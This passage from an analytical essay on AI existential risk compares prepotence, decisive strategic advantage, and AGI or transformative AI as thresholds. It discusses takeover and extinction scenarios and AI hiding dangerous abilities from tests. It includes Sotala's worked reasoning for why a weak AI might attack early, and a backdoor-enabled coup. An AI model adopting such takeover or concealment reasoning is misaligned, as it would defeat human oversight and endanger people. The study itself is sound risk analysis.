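The margin has to last until the next assessment, and for as long as people need to act on the result. Anthropic's earlier policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company admitted that it could not confidently predict how much of a buffer it had. With the figures from its example of doubled progress, the equivalent of six times as much computing power takes

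12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 10 months

at the normal pace, and about 5 months at the doubled pace. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a sixfold margin could run out between two of them, although it also promises extra reports on much riskier models. The margin would need to be wider still if abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, which Anthropic lists as another limitation of its risk report.

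A margin helps only if somebody acts when a system enters it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether people lose control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, but only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. A developer facing competition may therefore continue even after its system enters the margin.

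### The cost of false alarms

In the example with the better test, 495 of the 585 flagged systems are harmless, so 85% of the alarms are false. Holding those systems back would mean losing the benefits they could have brought. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its makers have started to fix. An assessor who blocked every model with dangerous cyber abilities would also have prevented that work.

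Precautions take time, staff and money even when nobody has raised an alarm. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, although no incident had prompted this. A six-week delay matters because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Critch and Krueger also warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop listening after too many unreasonable alarms.

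A second, independent test of the flagged systems would reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the better test, and passing it were enough for release, about 25 harmless systems would remain blocked instead of 495. But 9 of the 90 flagged dangerous systems would also pass, so 19 dangerous systems would reach the public instead of 10. Since a prepotent system could do irreversible damage, it would be better to use the second test to decide which systems to investigate first, and to release a flagged system only after finding out why the first test flagged it.

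### Recognising the three cases

A spreading fleet of AI copies would be the easiest case of prepotence to recognise before release, because developers can test whether a model can copy itself and adapt to new defences. A reassuring test result would still depend on the model not concealing these abilities and on defenders keeping their ability to respond.

The machine economy would probably become prepotent after deployment, and no test of a single model would reveal it. To detect it, somebody would have to monitor how long the firms could run without human labour and how many people a shutdown would kill. No company's thresholds cover either for the economy as a whole.

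The most important thing to establish about the obedient state system is whether it would still stop if it could successfully refuse. Even if it obeyed a thousand orders to stop during exercises, it might have recognised them as exercises and might behave differently in a real dispute. Its government might also keep the test results secret, leaving other countries to judge the system without them.

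## Judging whether humans could survive it

People may be able to survive an AI's transformation of the Earth even if they can no longer stop it. Critch and Krueger use the term "misaligned prepotent AI" (MPAI) only for systems that would bring about "conditions under which the human species is unable to survive".

### What "misaligned" leaves out

Most writers use "misaligned" more broadly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses it for AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses it for AI that goes egregiously against its developer's intentions and that no other group of people controls. Under both definitions, an AI can be misaligned without causing any deaths.

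An AI can fit either the broad or the narrow meaning without fitting the other. An AI that seized all power against its makers' wishes but kept everyone alive under a permanent tyranny would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, but it would not be MPAI. If an AI wiped out humanity on its owner's orders, it would be MPAI even though it did what its owner wanted.

Critch and Krueger chose survival as the dividing line because people can agree on it more easily than on what would count as alignment with all of humanity. Human preferences are vague, changeable and often in conflict. Extinction is more concrete, and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. People could still disagree about whether humanity had died out if digital copies of human minds outlived the last biological humans. Critch and Krueger leave that debate aside and accept that a different line might suit other purposes.

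Critch and Krueger also leave out two outcomes that Nick Bostrom counts as existential risks. In "permanent stagnation", civilisation survives but never reaches technological maturity. In "flawed realization", civilisation reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismal and irreparable. They wanted to avoid arguing about which futures are bad enough to count, and thought most readers wouldn't expect "existential" to cover such outcomes.

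The case for Bostrom's wider notion is that extinction is terrible partly because it ends everything people might have gone on to do, and a permanent tyranny could also prevent much of that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate existential outcome. It defines this as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it, though people may remain alive and even prosperous.

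The narrow definition is still useful as a label, because assessors are more likely to agree on whether humans could survive a system than on whether it would ruin the future. But nobody should be reassured that a prepotent AI is "not misaligned" in this sense, since it could still ruin the future. An assessor should also report what kind of life the survivors would have and whether they could change it.

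### An AI that kills once and shuts down

Critch and Krueger's claim that every unsurvivable AI is "automatically prepotent" may seem wrong for an AI that releases a deadly disease and then switches itself off forever. No machine is left to stop. But the unstoppability clause concerns the AI's impact, which in this case is the epidemic. The claim then follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the AI is unsurvivable, so people cannot survive its effects.
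2. Suppose also that people could stop or reverse those effects before the last of them died.
3. Then they could survive, which contradicts the first step.

An unsurvivable AI therefore always satisfies the unstoppability clause, though whether extinction satisfies the impact clause remains a matter of judgement.

The argument also shows when the AI becomes prepotent. If it waited a month before acting and anyone could unplug it in that time, people could still prevent their extinction. It would become both unsurvivable and prepotent once unplugging it could no longer save them. If they could contain the epidemic even after its release, the AI would not be unsurvivable.

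### Extinction that people could have prevented

Critch and Krueger use "extinctive AI" for prepotent systems that lead to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. Suppose an unstoppable machine industry slowly poisoned the air, and people died out because they kept putting off building sealed settlements with their own food and oxygen supplies. The industry would be prepotent and extinctive but not unsurvivable, because the settlements could have kept people alive.

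Few cases would meet this description exactly, because people would have to remain able to prevent extinction until the very end. If people gradually stopped having children because they preferred the company of machines, they would have centuries to change their minds. But once the youngest survivors were too old to have children, it would be too late, unless they had technology that could replace pregnancy. Many cases of neglect would therefore become unsurvivable a few decades before extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction.

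An AI might cause human extinction even though people could have prevented it by agreeing to switch the AI off. On the unanimity reading, that AI was not prepotent, so it does not count as extinctive AI either.

Critch and Krueger don't pursue the category further, because they suspect that prepotent AI would be unsurvivable by default.

### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger call their case for that suspicion the Human Fragility Argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

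1. People can live only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and suitable temperatures, air pressure and radiation levels. Machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars.
2. A prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and people could neither stop nor reverse the change.
3. Many such changes would break at least one of these limits if they continued for long enough.
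4. Most possible future states of the Earth would therefore be unsurvivable, and a prepotent AI deployed without any effort to make it safe would probably bring one about.

The argument does not require the AI to dislike people or even to have a goal. Nor does any particular disaster have to be likely, because there are so many ways to make the planet uninhabitable. For example, if a change had a 5% chance of breaking each of 20 limits, and the chances were independent, the probability that it would break at least one would be

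1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

In reality the chances would be related, since the same factories might pollute both air and water, and the total could be much lower.

There is a gap between the second and third premises, because the impact clause requires a change only as large as the one humanity has already made and survived. An AI whose impact barely matched humanity's would not have to break any of the limits. The argument therefore needs the change to continue much further or take a more dangerous form. Critch and Krueger point out that human activity has begun to threaten the species, so the margin may be small. People also had a reason to phase out CFCs because they had to live under the damaged ozone layer, whereas automated factories might not need its protection.

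People can also survive outside the natural limits if machines maintain the right conditions around them, as they do for astronauts. People could therefore survive on a changed planet if they could keep enough shelters running, or if the machines did it for them.

### Developers do not choose at random

Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated AI to an arbitrarily generated planet, on which humans would almost certainly die. Similar reasoning is common elsewhere. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, attributes to 12 speakers an argument that includes the claim that most possible goals leave no place for humans.

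But developers don't pick an AI at random from all possible ones. Almost every possible arrangement of an aircraft's parts would fail to fly, yet aircraft fly because engineers choose the few arrangements that work. Let s be the share of possible prepotent systems that people would survive, and let k be how many times likelier developers are to build any given survivable system than any given unsurvivable one. The chance that the system they build is survivable is

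ks ÷ (ks + 1 − s).

Developers' selection multiplies the odds of getting a survivable system by some factor k. If only one possible system in a million is survivable and developers choose at random, k is 1 and the chance of getting a survivable one is one in a million. If k is a million, the chance is about 50%, and if k is 100 million, it is about 99%. We therefore learn very little from counting possible systems unless we also know how well developers select among them.

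Critch and Krueger largely concede this. They write that the risk depends on the distribution the technology comes from, and that safety efforts change that distribution. Their conclusion applies only where nobody makes such an effort. They don't say how much effort would be enough, or claim that any existing level of care is too low.

The comparison with aircraft is also too hopeful, because aircraft engineers could learn from crashes. Competition might even push k below 1, if systems that ignored human needs grew faster and attracted more investment.

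Research on other dangerous technologies is divided on whether catastrophic failures can be avoided. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually fail catastrophically. Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that well-managed systems can run for decades without an incident. But a prepotent AI would have to remain safe indefinitely. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% each year, the total risk would be about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000 years.

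Redwood Research estimates that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25% chance that every human died within 300 years as a result, and that on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. It agrees with Critch and Krueger that industrial expansion would kill everyone by default. But it thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, so an AI with even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might spare them.

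It puts the chance of at least a slight preference at about 85%, and the chance that such a preference would fail to protect people at about 20%. For example, the AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or competing AI systems might fail to agree on a delay. The chance that the preference exists and is sufficient is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. A reader replied that the chance of the AI caring at all was at most 10–15%, which would reduce the result to about 10%.

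These are guesses, and Redwood Research describes the notes as fairly low-effort. They also assume that the AI has preferences, which a market of competing programs might not have. Still, they address how much the machines would have to give up to keep people alive, which the Human Fragility Argument leaves out.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Vermeer, who assessed ways to fight a rogue AI for RAND, also led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove this wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, without considering whether it would try.

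They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead, because people are so numerous and widely dispersed.
- **Pathogens** were a plausible extinction threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
- **Changing the climate** would not cause extinction through ordinary warming, since people could move towards the poles. However, much stronger and longer-lasting industrial gases could in principle leave nowhere habitable.

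Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard, but not impossible, to cause, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and keep working without human support. The team thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail.

The last requirement makes extinction through a single lethal act unlikely. The AI would have to keep acting against survivors even after society began to collapse. Vermeer notes that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. By Critch and Krueger's definition, an AI that killed everyone except those few thousand would not be misaligned.

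In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI need not kill nearly everyone to take control. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. The Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three threats in the study.

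The objection is right that the study has a limit, although the analogy does not show that the whole world would surrender so easily. RAND considered an AI that had to gain control of dangerous systems while hiding from people who could still resist. A prepotent machine industry might already own the factories and have no need to hide or persuade anyone. It could also kill people through pollution without aiming for extinction. RAND's findings are therefore better evidence about how hard it would be to cause extinction from today's position than about whether people would survive a system that was already prepotent.

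The finding about industrial gases gives the Human Fragility Argument some support, because an unstoppable industry might release such gases as waste. Someone who predicts extinction this way would still have to explain why the industry would produce enough of them and why no shelters would last. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, evidence that AI could cause a great disaster does not show that adaptation and recovery would fail everywhere.

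### Five ways an unsurvivable system gets deployed

Critch and Krueger classify MPAI deployments by asking questions about the developers. Each case goes in the first row of the table that fits it.

| What happened | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No single team was mainly responsible for the system | Uncoordinated development | Two groups release harmless products that become dangerous in combination |
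| The team did not realise that the system was or would become prepotent | Unrecognized prepotence | Tests miss a crucial ability |
| The team did not realise that people would be unable to survive it | Unrecognized misalignment | The makers knowingly deploy a prepotent system to help the world, and wrongly believe it is safe |
| The deployment happened without the team's permission | Involuntary deployment | Hackers steal the system and run it |
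| The team allowed the deployment | Voluntary deployment | A terrorist group hopes to control the system and threaten its enemies |

Developers might also deploy the system voluntarily because they are indifferent to human survival, or because someone, possibly an AI, has confused them with bad moral arguments.

Better alignment methods would help most with the third type. They would do little against people who do not care whether humanity survives, and would not stop a theft. A race between developers can make several types more likely at once, because teams in a hurry may neglect coordination, testing and security.

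The order of the rows affects the classification. If hackers stole a system whose makers did not know it was prepotent, the case would count as unrecognized prepotence, even though the theft caused the deployment. Anyone who used the types to decide how much to spend on security would underestimate the danger of theft.

### Survival in the three cases

The spreading fleet would probably leave survivors. Copying software does not change the air or water, and even a long failure of power and food supplies would probably not kill every isolated community. That could change if the fleet gained control of heavy industry.

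The machine economy is the case that best fits the Human Fragility Argument. Critch and Krueger expect its resource use and waste to be dangerous unless the leading firms agree to protect the environment and support people who contribute nothing to production. A single owner could spare people and lose little, but a firm that did so alone might fall behind its rivals, so people's survival would depend on whether the firms could coordinate.

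The obedient state system would probably not cause extinction, because the officials who give the orders want to live. It could keep everyone else under permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's wider sense but would not make the system MPAI. If the officials ordered it to cause human extinction, it would obey.

### Whether to build a survivable one

Critch and Krueger accept that people could survive some prepotent AI if its makers took great care and its safeguards held forever. But they regard trying to build one as an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, and ask, "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" That would let people keep many of AI's benefits and still correct mistakes.

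Some people think refusing to build prepotent AI is dangerous. They argue that an AI its owners can stop and redirect is easier to use as a weapon than one with a fixed and humane purpose. They also argue that a worldwide ban on prepotent AI would need an enforcer that nobody could ever defeat, and that such an enforcer might itself be prepotent.

The argument about weapons is a good reason to worry about who controls a stoppable AI. But giving an AI a fixed purpose replaces the risk of bad orders with the risk of a bad design that nobody can repair. The argument about enforcement is weaker, because inspectors and courts can enforce a ban that everyone could still agree to repeal. Enforcement would be unstoppable only if machines carried it out regardless of what people wanted.

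The case for building a prepotent AI is stronger if somebody else is likely to deploy an unsurvivable system first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that, and a protective prepotent AI would remove the danger but has a 10% chance of being unsurvivable itself. Building it would halve the risk. But if treaties and stoppable defensive AI could reduce the risk from 20% to 8%, not building it would be safer.

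The 10% would also be the developers' own estimate for a system they could not fully test. If several groups made this calculation, the one that most underestimated the danger might build its system first. Before deploying a protective prepotent AI, developers would therefore need strong evidence from outside their group that no stoppable defence could reduce the risk as much.

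## Prepotence or decisive strategic advantage as the danger threshold

Prepotence is a loss of control by all of humanity. People could also lose control of the future to other people who own the strongest AI. Nick Bostrom's older concept of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) covers both. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination", as Sotala (2018) quotes him in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. A government or a company could also hold a DSA.

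Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a worldwide dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. A project with a decisive technological lead could become a singleton by preventing everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

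### Why a leading project might take over

Bostrom's argument starts from the gap between the leading project and the next one. According to Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary she wrote for a reading group, the leaders of some past technology projects were between a few months and a few years ahead. Such a gap matters more if AI improves quickly while it lasts. Suppose that two projects both double their capability every T months, and one is L months ahead. The leader's capability is then

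2^(L/T)

times the other's. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 times if capability doubles every year, but 64 times if it doubles every month. A project that starts just behind the leader could therefore still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom also expected a machine to be more likely than people to use a decisive strategic advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* suggests one reason is that people hesitate to bet everything they have on a 50% chance of doubling it, while a machine might not. The United States faced a similar choice when it was the only country with practical atomic weapons. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people who would die.

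Paul Christiano, whose objection Grace published with her summary, doubted that a small group could get so far ahead. Inventors usually sell a new technology widely because they earn more that way, and a small group does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. When a reader objected that the team could steal wealth or overpower armies instead, Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious repercussions. His reply is convincing for a company that governments can still overpower, but much less so for a decisive strategic advantage held by a government with its own army.

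### How the two thresholds differ

A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over every rival, human or machine, whereas prepotence is relative to humanity alone. If two hostile superintelligences could each defeat all the world's armies but not each other, neither would have a decisive strategic advantage, but people still could not stop either of them.

Domination also requires an agent with aims. Critch and Krueger avoided that assumption, so a group of machines with no common goal can be prepotent. Bostrom's idea of an agent is broad enough to include values that everyone shares, or a moral code that has spread to everyone because it rewards those who follow it. Even so, the competition in the machine economy is not a singleton, because Bostrom holds that every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The firms in that economy might be unable to agree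 even to keep the air breathable, and they are dangerous largely because no singleton governs them.

A world under somebody's domination need not look very different. Bostrom imagined a machine singleton that those living under it hardly noticed, because it only enforced a few background conditions such as security. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might also never use it. A prepotent AI, by contrast, would transform the Earth if somebody deployed it, but it would not necessarily leave anybody in charge.

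Finally, people can hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but an AI that its owners can still stop is not prepotent on the unanimity reading. The two thresholds are much closer on the feasible-coordination reading, because owners with a DSA could refuse to stop their AI and nobody could force them to.

### Where the cases fall

The table uses the unanimity reading.

| | Prepotent | Not prepotent |
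|---|---|---|
| **Someone or something holds a DSA** | A single rogue superintelligence that takes over and transforms the Earth | The obedient state system, if it could defeat all other countries and its government can stop it |
| **Nobody holds a DSA** | The machine economy, once even a united humanity could not stop it | Present AI systems, and a spreading fleet that people can still remove |

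If the officials lost the ability to stop the obedient state system, it would no longer belong in its cell. It might then hold the decisive strategic advantage itself, or it might keep carrying out its last orders.

The machine economy can do far more than any government without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that AI could contribute more to the world than all of humanity and still not be "a strategic unit", because different people and organisations control different copies. The machine economy would have a ruler only if one firm or AI system subdued the others.

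A group of AI copies would be prepotent if nobody could remove them and they had gained control of enough industry to transform the Earth. They would hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if they could also act together to rule. An AI that killed everyone with a disease and then shut down could also be prepotent without a DSA, since no ruler would be left.

On current evidence, today's systems belong in the bottom right cell. In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI of the time was too limited in its abilities and uses to pose an existential risk. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI has rated models Critical for cybersecurity. A better reason is that people still own and maintain the computers that AI runs on. The evidence against a DSA is that the leading American companies are often only months apart, and that several countries could answer an attempt at conquest with nuclear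 weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect every unreleased model, so this judgement could be wrong.

### Ten million deaths without domination

Kaj Sotala, who wrote a book chapter on how AI might cause catastrophes, argued that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is too high a threshold for danger. He pointed out that an AI has a reason to turn against people before it holds a DSA if other AI systems are also preparing to take over. In the usual story, the AI has no such reason, so it cooperates with people until it holds a DSA.

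Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of succeeding today. In a year its chance would be 60% if no rival had acted by then, but there is a 90% chance that one will have. If a rival's attempt would ruin its own, waiting gives it only

0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

A weak AI system might reason that it would do better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala describes a scenario in which several weak systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Some might only be trying to protect themselves against stronger AI, not to rule the world.

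He therefore proposed watching for a "major strategic advantage", "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counted a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. Such a disaster could also weaken the institutions needed to control the next dangerous AI.

The lower bar is useful for preventing mass deaths, but it does not mark a loss of control. Whoever commands a large nuclear arsenal already has this much power, because they could start a world war. A death toll is also a poor measure of gradual change. Sotala lists a "gradual takeover", in which companies and governments hand work over to AI until they depend on it, as an example of a major strategic advantage. But the main loss there is that people no longer make the decisions, which could happen without ten million deaths. Prepotence describes that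 danger better, provided that even a united humanity could no longer take back control.

### Whether slow progress could still produce a DSA

If AI improves gradually and many projects share the progress, it is harder to see how one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this could still happen. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

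1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. At sea, for example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.
2. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 and 0.3 years is worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.
3. A project could keep such a lead, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet it still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

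Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a DSA in such a future. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

For example, suppose a project has 90 ideas its closest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 ideas a year. The project is three years ahead. If the rival's research becomes ten times as fast, it discovers 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would have to keep 900 ideas from the rival. It could do so if it made all its discoveries itself, since its own research would speed up too. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, the rival would have those as well, and the project's lead in time would shrink.

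The mistake removes the main support for the 30% estimate, but it does not show that a DSA is impossible. Kokotajlo still thought a company would probably gain one if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also reported that Christiano found it plausible that a major country, but not a company, could pull ahead and win a war. Kokotajlo answered that a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, could take over the government through lobbying and intrigue rather than war. Christiano's point about confiscation would then no longer apply, because the company would control the people who could order it.

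### States that race for dominance

More recent work mostly asks whether a country, usually the United States or China, could gain a DSA. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, by staff of the campaign group ControlAI and the company Conjecture, uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain one. On this view, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader then uses AI to develop weapons and defences that let it disarm its rivals easily, and forces them to end their AI programmes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper quotes, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

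Nuclear retaliation is the hardest obstacle to overcome. As Pimpale explains, deterrence works only if a country's leaders are able and willing to strike back, their weapons survive the first attack, and the damage would matter to the attacker. A DSA has to defeat at least one of these conditions. Suppose that a rival has ten missile submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is

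0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.5% chance against each one. Good missile defences would reduce the number it had to destroy, but a country that had never fought such a war could hardly be sure they would work. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction.

A rival with slightly weaker AI is also much harder to defeat than one with none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive strategic advantage over competitors who had only today's AI, but not over those just behind the leader. It cites work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI progress is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Spies could also steal the leader's models, since companies' current cybersecurity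 cannot keep out a determined state.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the country that invents a technology may not benefit most from it. If AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the advantage might go to a country that used it more widely.

Even if none of these obstacles stopped the leader, its rivals might try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes states as seeking power for their own security, because they cannot rely on anyone else to protect them. If they believed, even wrongly, that another country was about to gain a DSA, they would have a strong motive to sabotage or bomb its data centres, which could start a war.

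The dominance doctrine also assumes that the leading country can control its AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the AI might be misaligned and seize power for itself, which could make pursuing a DSA through advanced AI a fundamentally flawed strategy. It suggests that aiming for one specific military capability may be much safer than building a superintelligence and letting it find one. In the table's terms, a country trying to create an obedient state system could create a rogue superintelligence by mistake.

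For a country to gain a DSA in this way, it would have to get well ahead, turn its lead into working weapons, avoid theft and sabotage, and keep control of the AI throughout. None of this work shows that a country could do all four, but very fast automated research would make the first two much easier. There is therefore a serious possibility that a major state could gain a DSA, but that is weak grounds for assuming that whoever wins the race will rule the world.

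Pimpale would count an advantage as a DSA only if its holder might plausibly have the political will to use it. By this test, a weapon that killed 99% of people might give a DSA to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The test is a sensible way to predict what a particular government will do, but it makes a poor warning threshold because a government's will can change much faster than its technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how an engineer could hide a backdoor in a powerful AI and use it for a "snap coup". Such a coup would put someone else in charge of the same weapons overnight.

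### What each threshold would miss

The best reason to watch for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is that the danger can come from the people who control an AI. A government that ruled the world with an obedient AI might oppress everyone for centuries, even if the AI were never prepotent. Bostrom points out that when an ordinary state turns bad, other states can invade it, take in its refugees or give its people an example to follow, but nobody could do this from outside a singleton, a single power ruling the world. Governments are also familiar with some of the warning signs, since they already try to estimate whether their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

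The best reason to watch for prepotence is that people could lose control even if no single actor rules the world. In the fictional history of the machine economy, nobody ever holds a decisive strategic advantage, so an observer who watched only for one would see no danger until people died out. The number of competing firms might even reassure that observer, although competition makes the firms so hard to stop.

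| Risk | Would watching for a DSA give warning? | Would watching for prepotence give warning? |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue superintelligence takes over | Yes, if it waits until it can win | Yes |
| One government rules everyone through an AI it can stop | Yes | No |
| Competing machines push people aside | No | Yes, but perhaps after real institutions have lost the ability to act |
| A weak AI kills ten million people in a failed attack | No | No |
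| A country bombs a rival's data centres for fear of its AI | Too late | No |

Sotala's lower threshold would cover the failed attack. Preventing the bombing would require monitoring what governments believe about each other's AI, because the war could begin before anyone crossed any of these thresholds.

The two main thresholds also support different policies. Someone who mainly fears a DSA has reason to favour spreading AI among many countries and companies, so that none gets too far ahead. That could intensify the competition that leads to the machine economy. Someone who mainly fears the machine economy may want a central authority that can make every firm slow down, but an authority strong enough to do that everywhere might amount to a singleton. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could prevent arms races and harmful kinds of competition, but that if it turned bad, a whole civilisation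 would turn bad with it.

It therefore seems best to assess a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and prepotence separately and to treat either as an emergency. If one government controls the AI, the DSA would probably come first, while officials could still switch the system off. Other countries might be unable to force them to, so governments would do best to agree on limits before any of them got that far ahead. If competing firms run the AI systems, prepotence could come first, and one group of machines might gain a DSA only later, by defeating all the others.

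## Prepotence, transformative AI or AGI as the event to forecast

To agree on limits in time, governments would need some idea of how long they have. Most forecasters of advanced AI try to predict when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, but people could lose control well before or after either one. AGI is defined by its range of abilities, and transformative AI by the size of the change it causes. AI is prepotent if people could not stop it or reverse its effects, and misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) is prepotent AI that humanity would not survive.

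### Rival definitions of transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI twice. In the rough version, it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In the detailed version, AI qualifies if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
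- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers.
- It is itself the main driver, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky notes that neither version strictly implies the other. A system could fit the description about jobs on the day its developers finished it, years before the economy changed. Forecasters who expected the same events could therefore give very different dates if they used different versions. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who came across the rough definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar.

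In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for much smaller changes, but require them to be "practically irreversible". They distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could change human well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only this last level matches Karnofsky's rough definition, so one reader could take a forecast of "transformative AI" to mean a change on the scale of electricity, while another could take it to mean one on the scale of the industrial revolution.

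Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include irreversibility in their definition of transformative AI, which brings it closer to prepotence, but they set a lower bar than prepotence's unstoppability clause. They count changes that would be extremely costly to undo, such as the adoption of electricity, since eliminating it would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. They also count AI that could cause such a change, even if it never does.

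### Rival definitions of AGI

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires "a single unified software system". According to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robotic equipment, and correctly answer at least 90% of a large set of exam questions.

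The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists, people with strong forecasting records and the general public, defines AGI by the work a system can do. The system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that failed in a single occupation would therefore not be AGI, even if it excelled in all the others. A footnote on the same page instead describes the test as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

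*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares AI with the cognitive abilities of well-educated people. A passage from the paper, reproduced on the Manifold prediction market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and warns that the paper's measure does not directly predict automation. An AI could therefore meet this standard and still be too expensive or unreliable for most employers.

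### Which could come first

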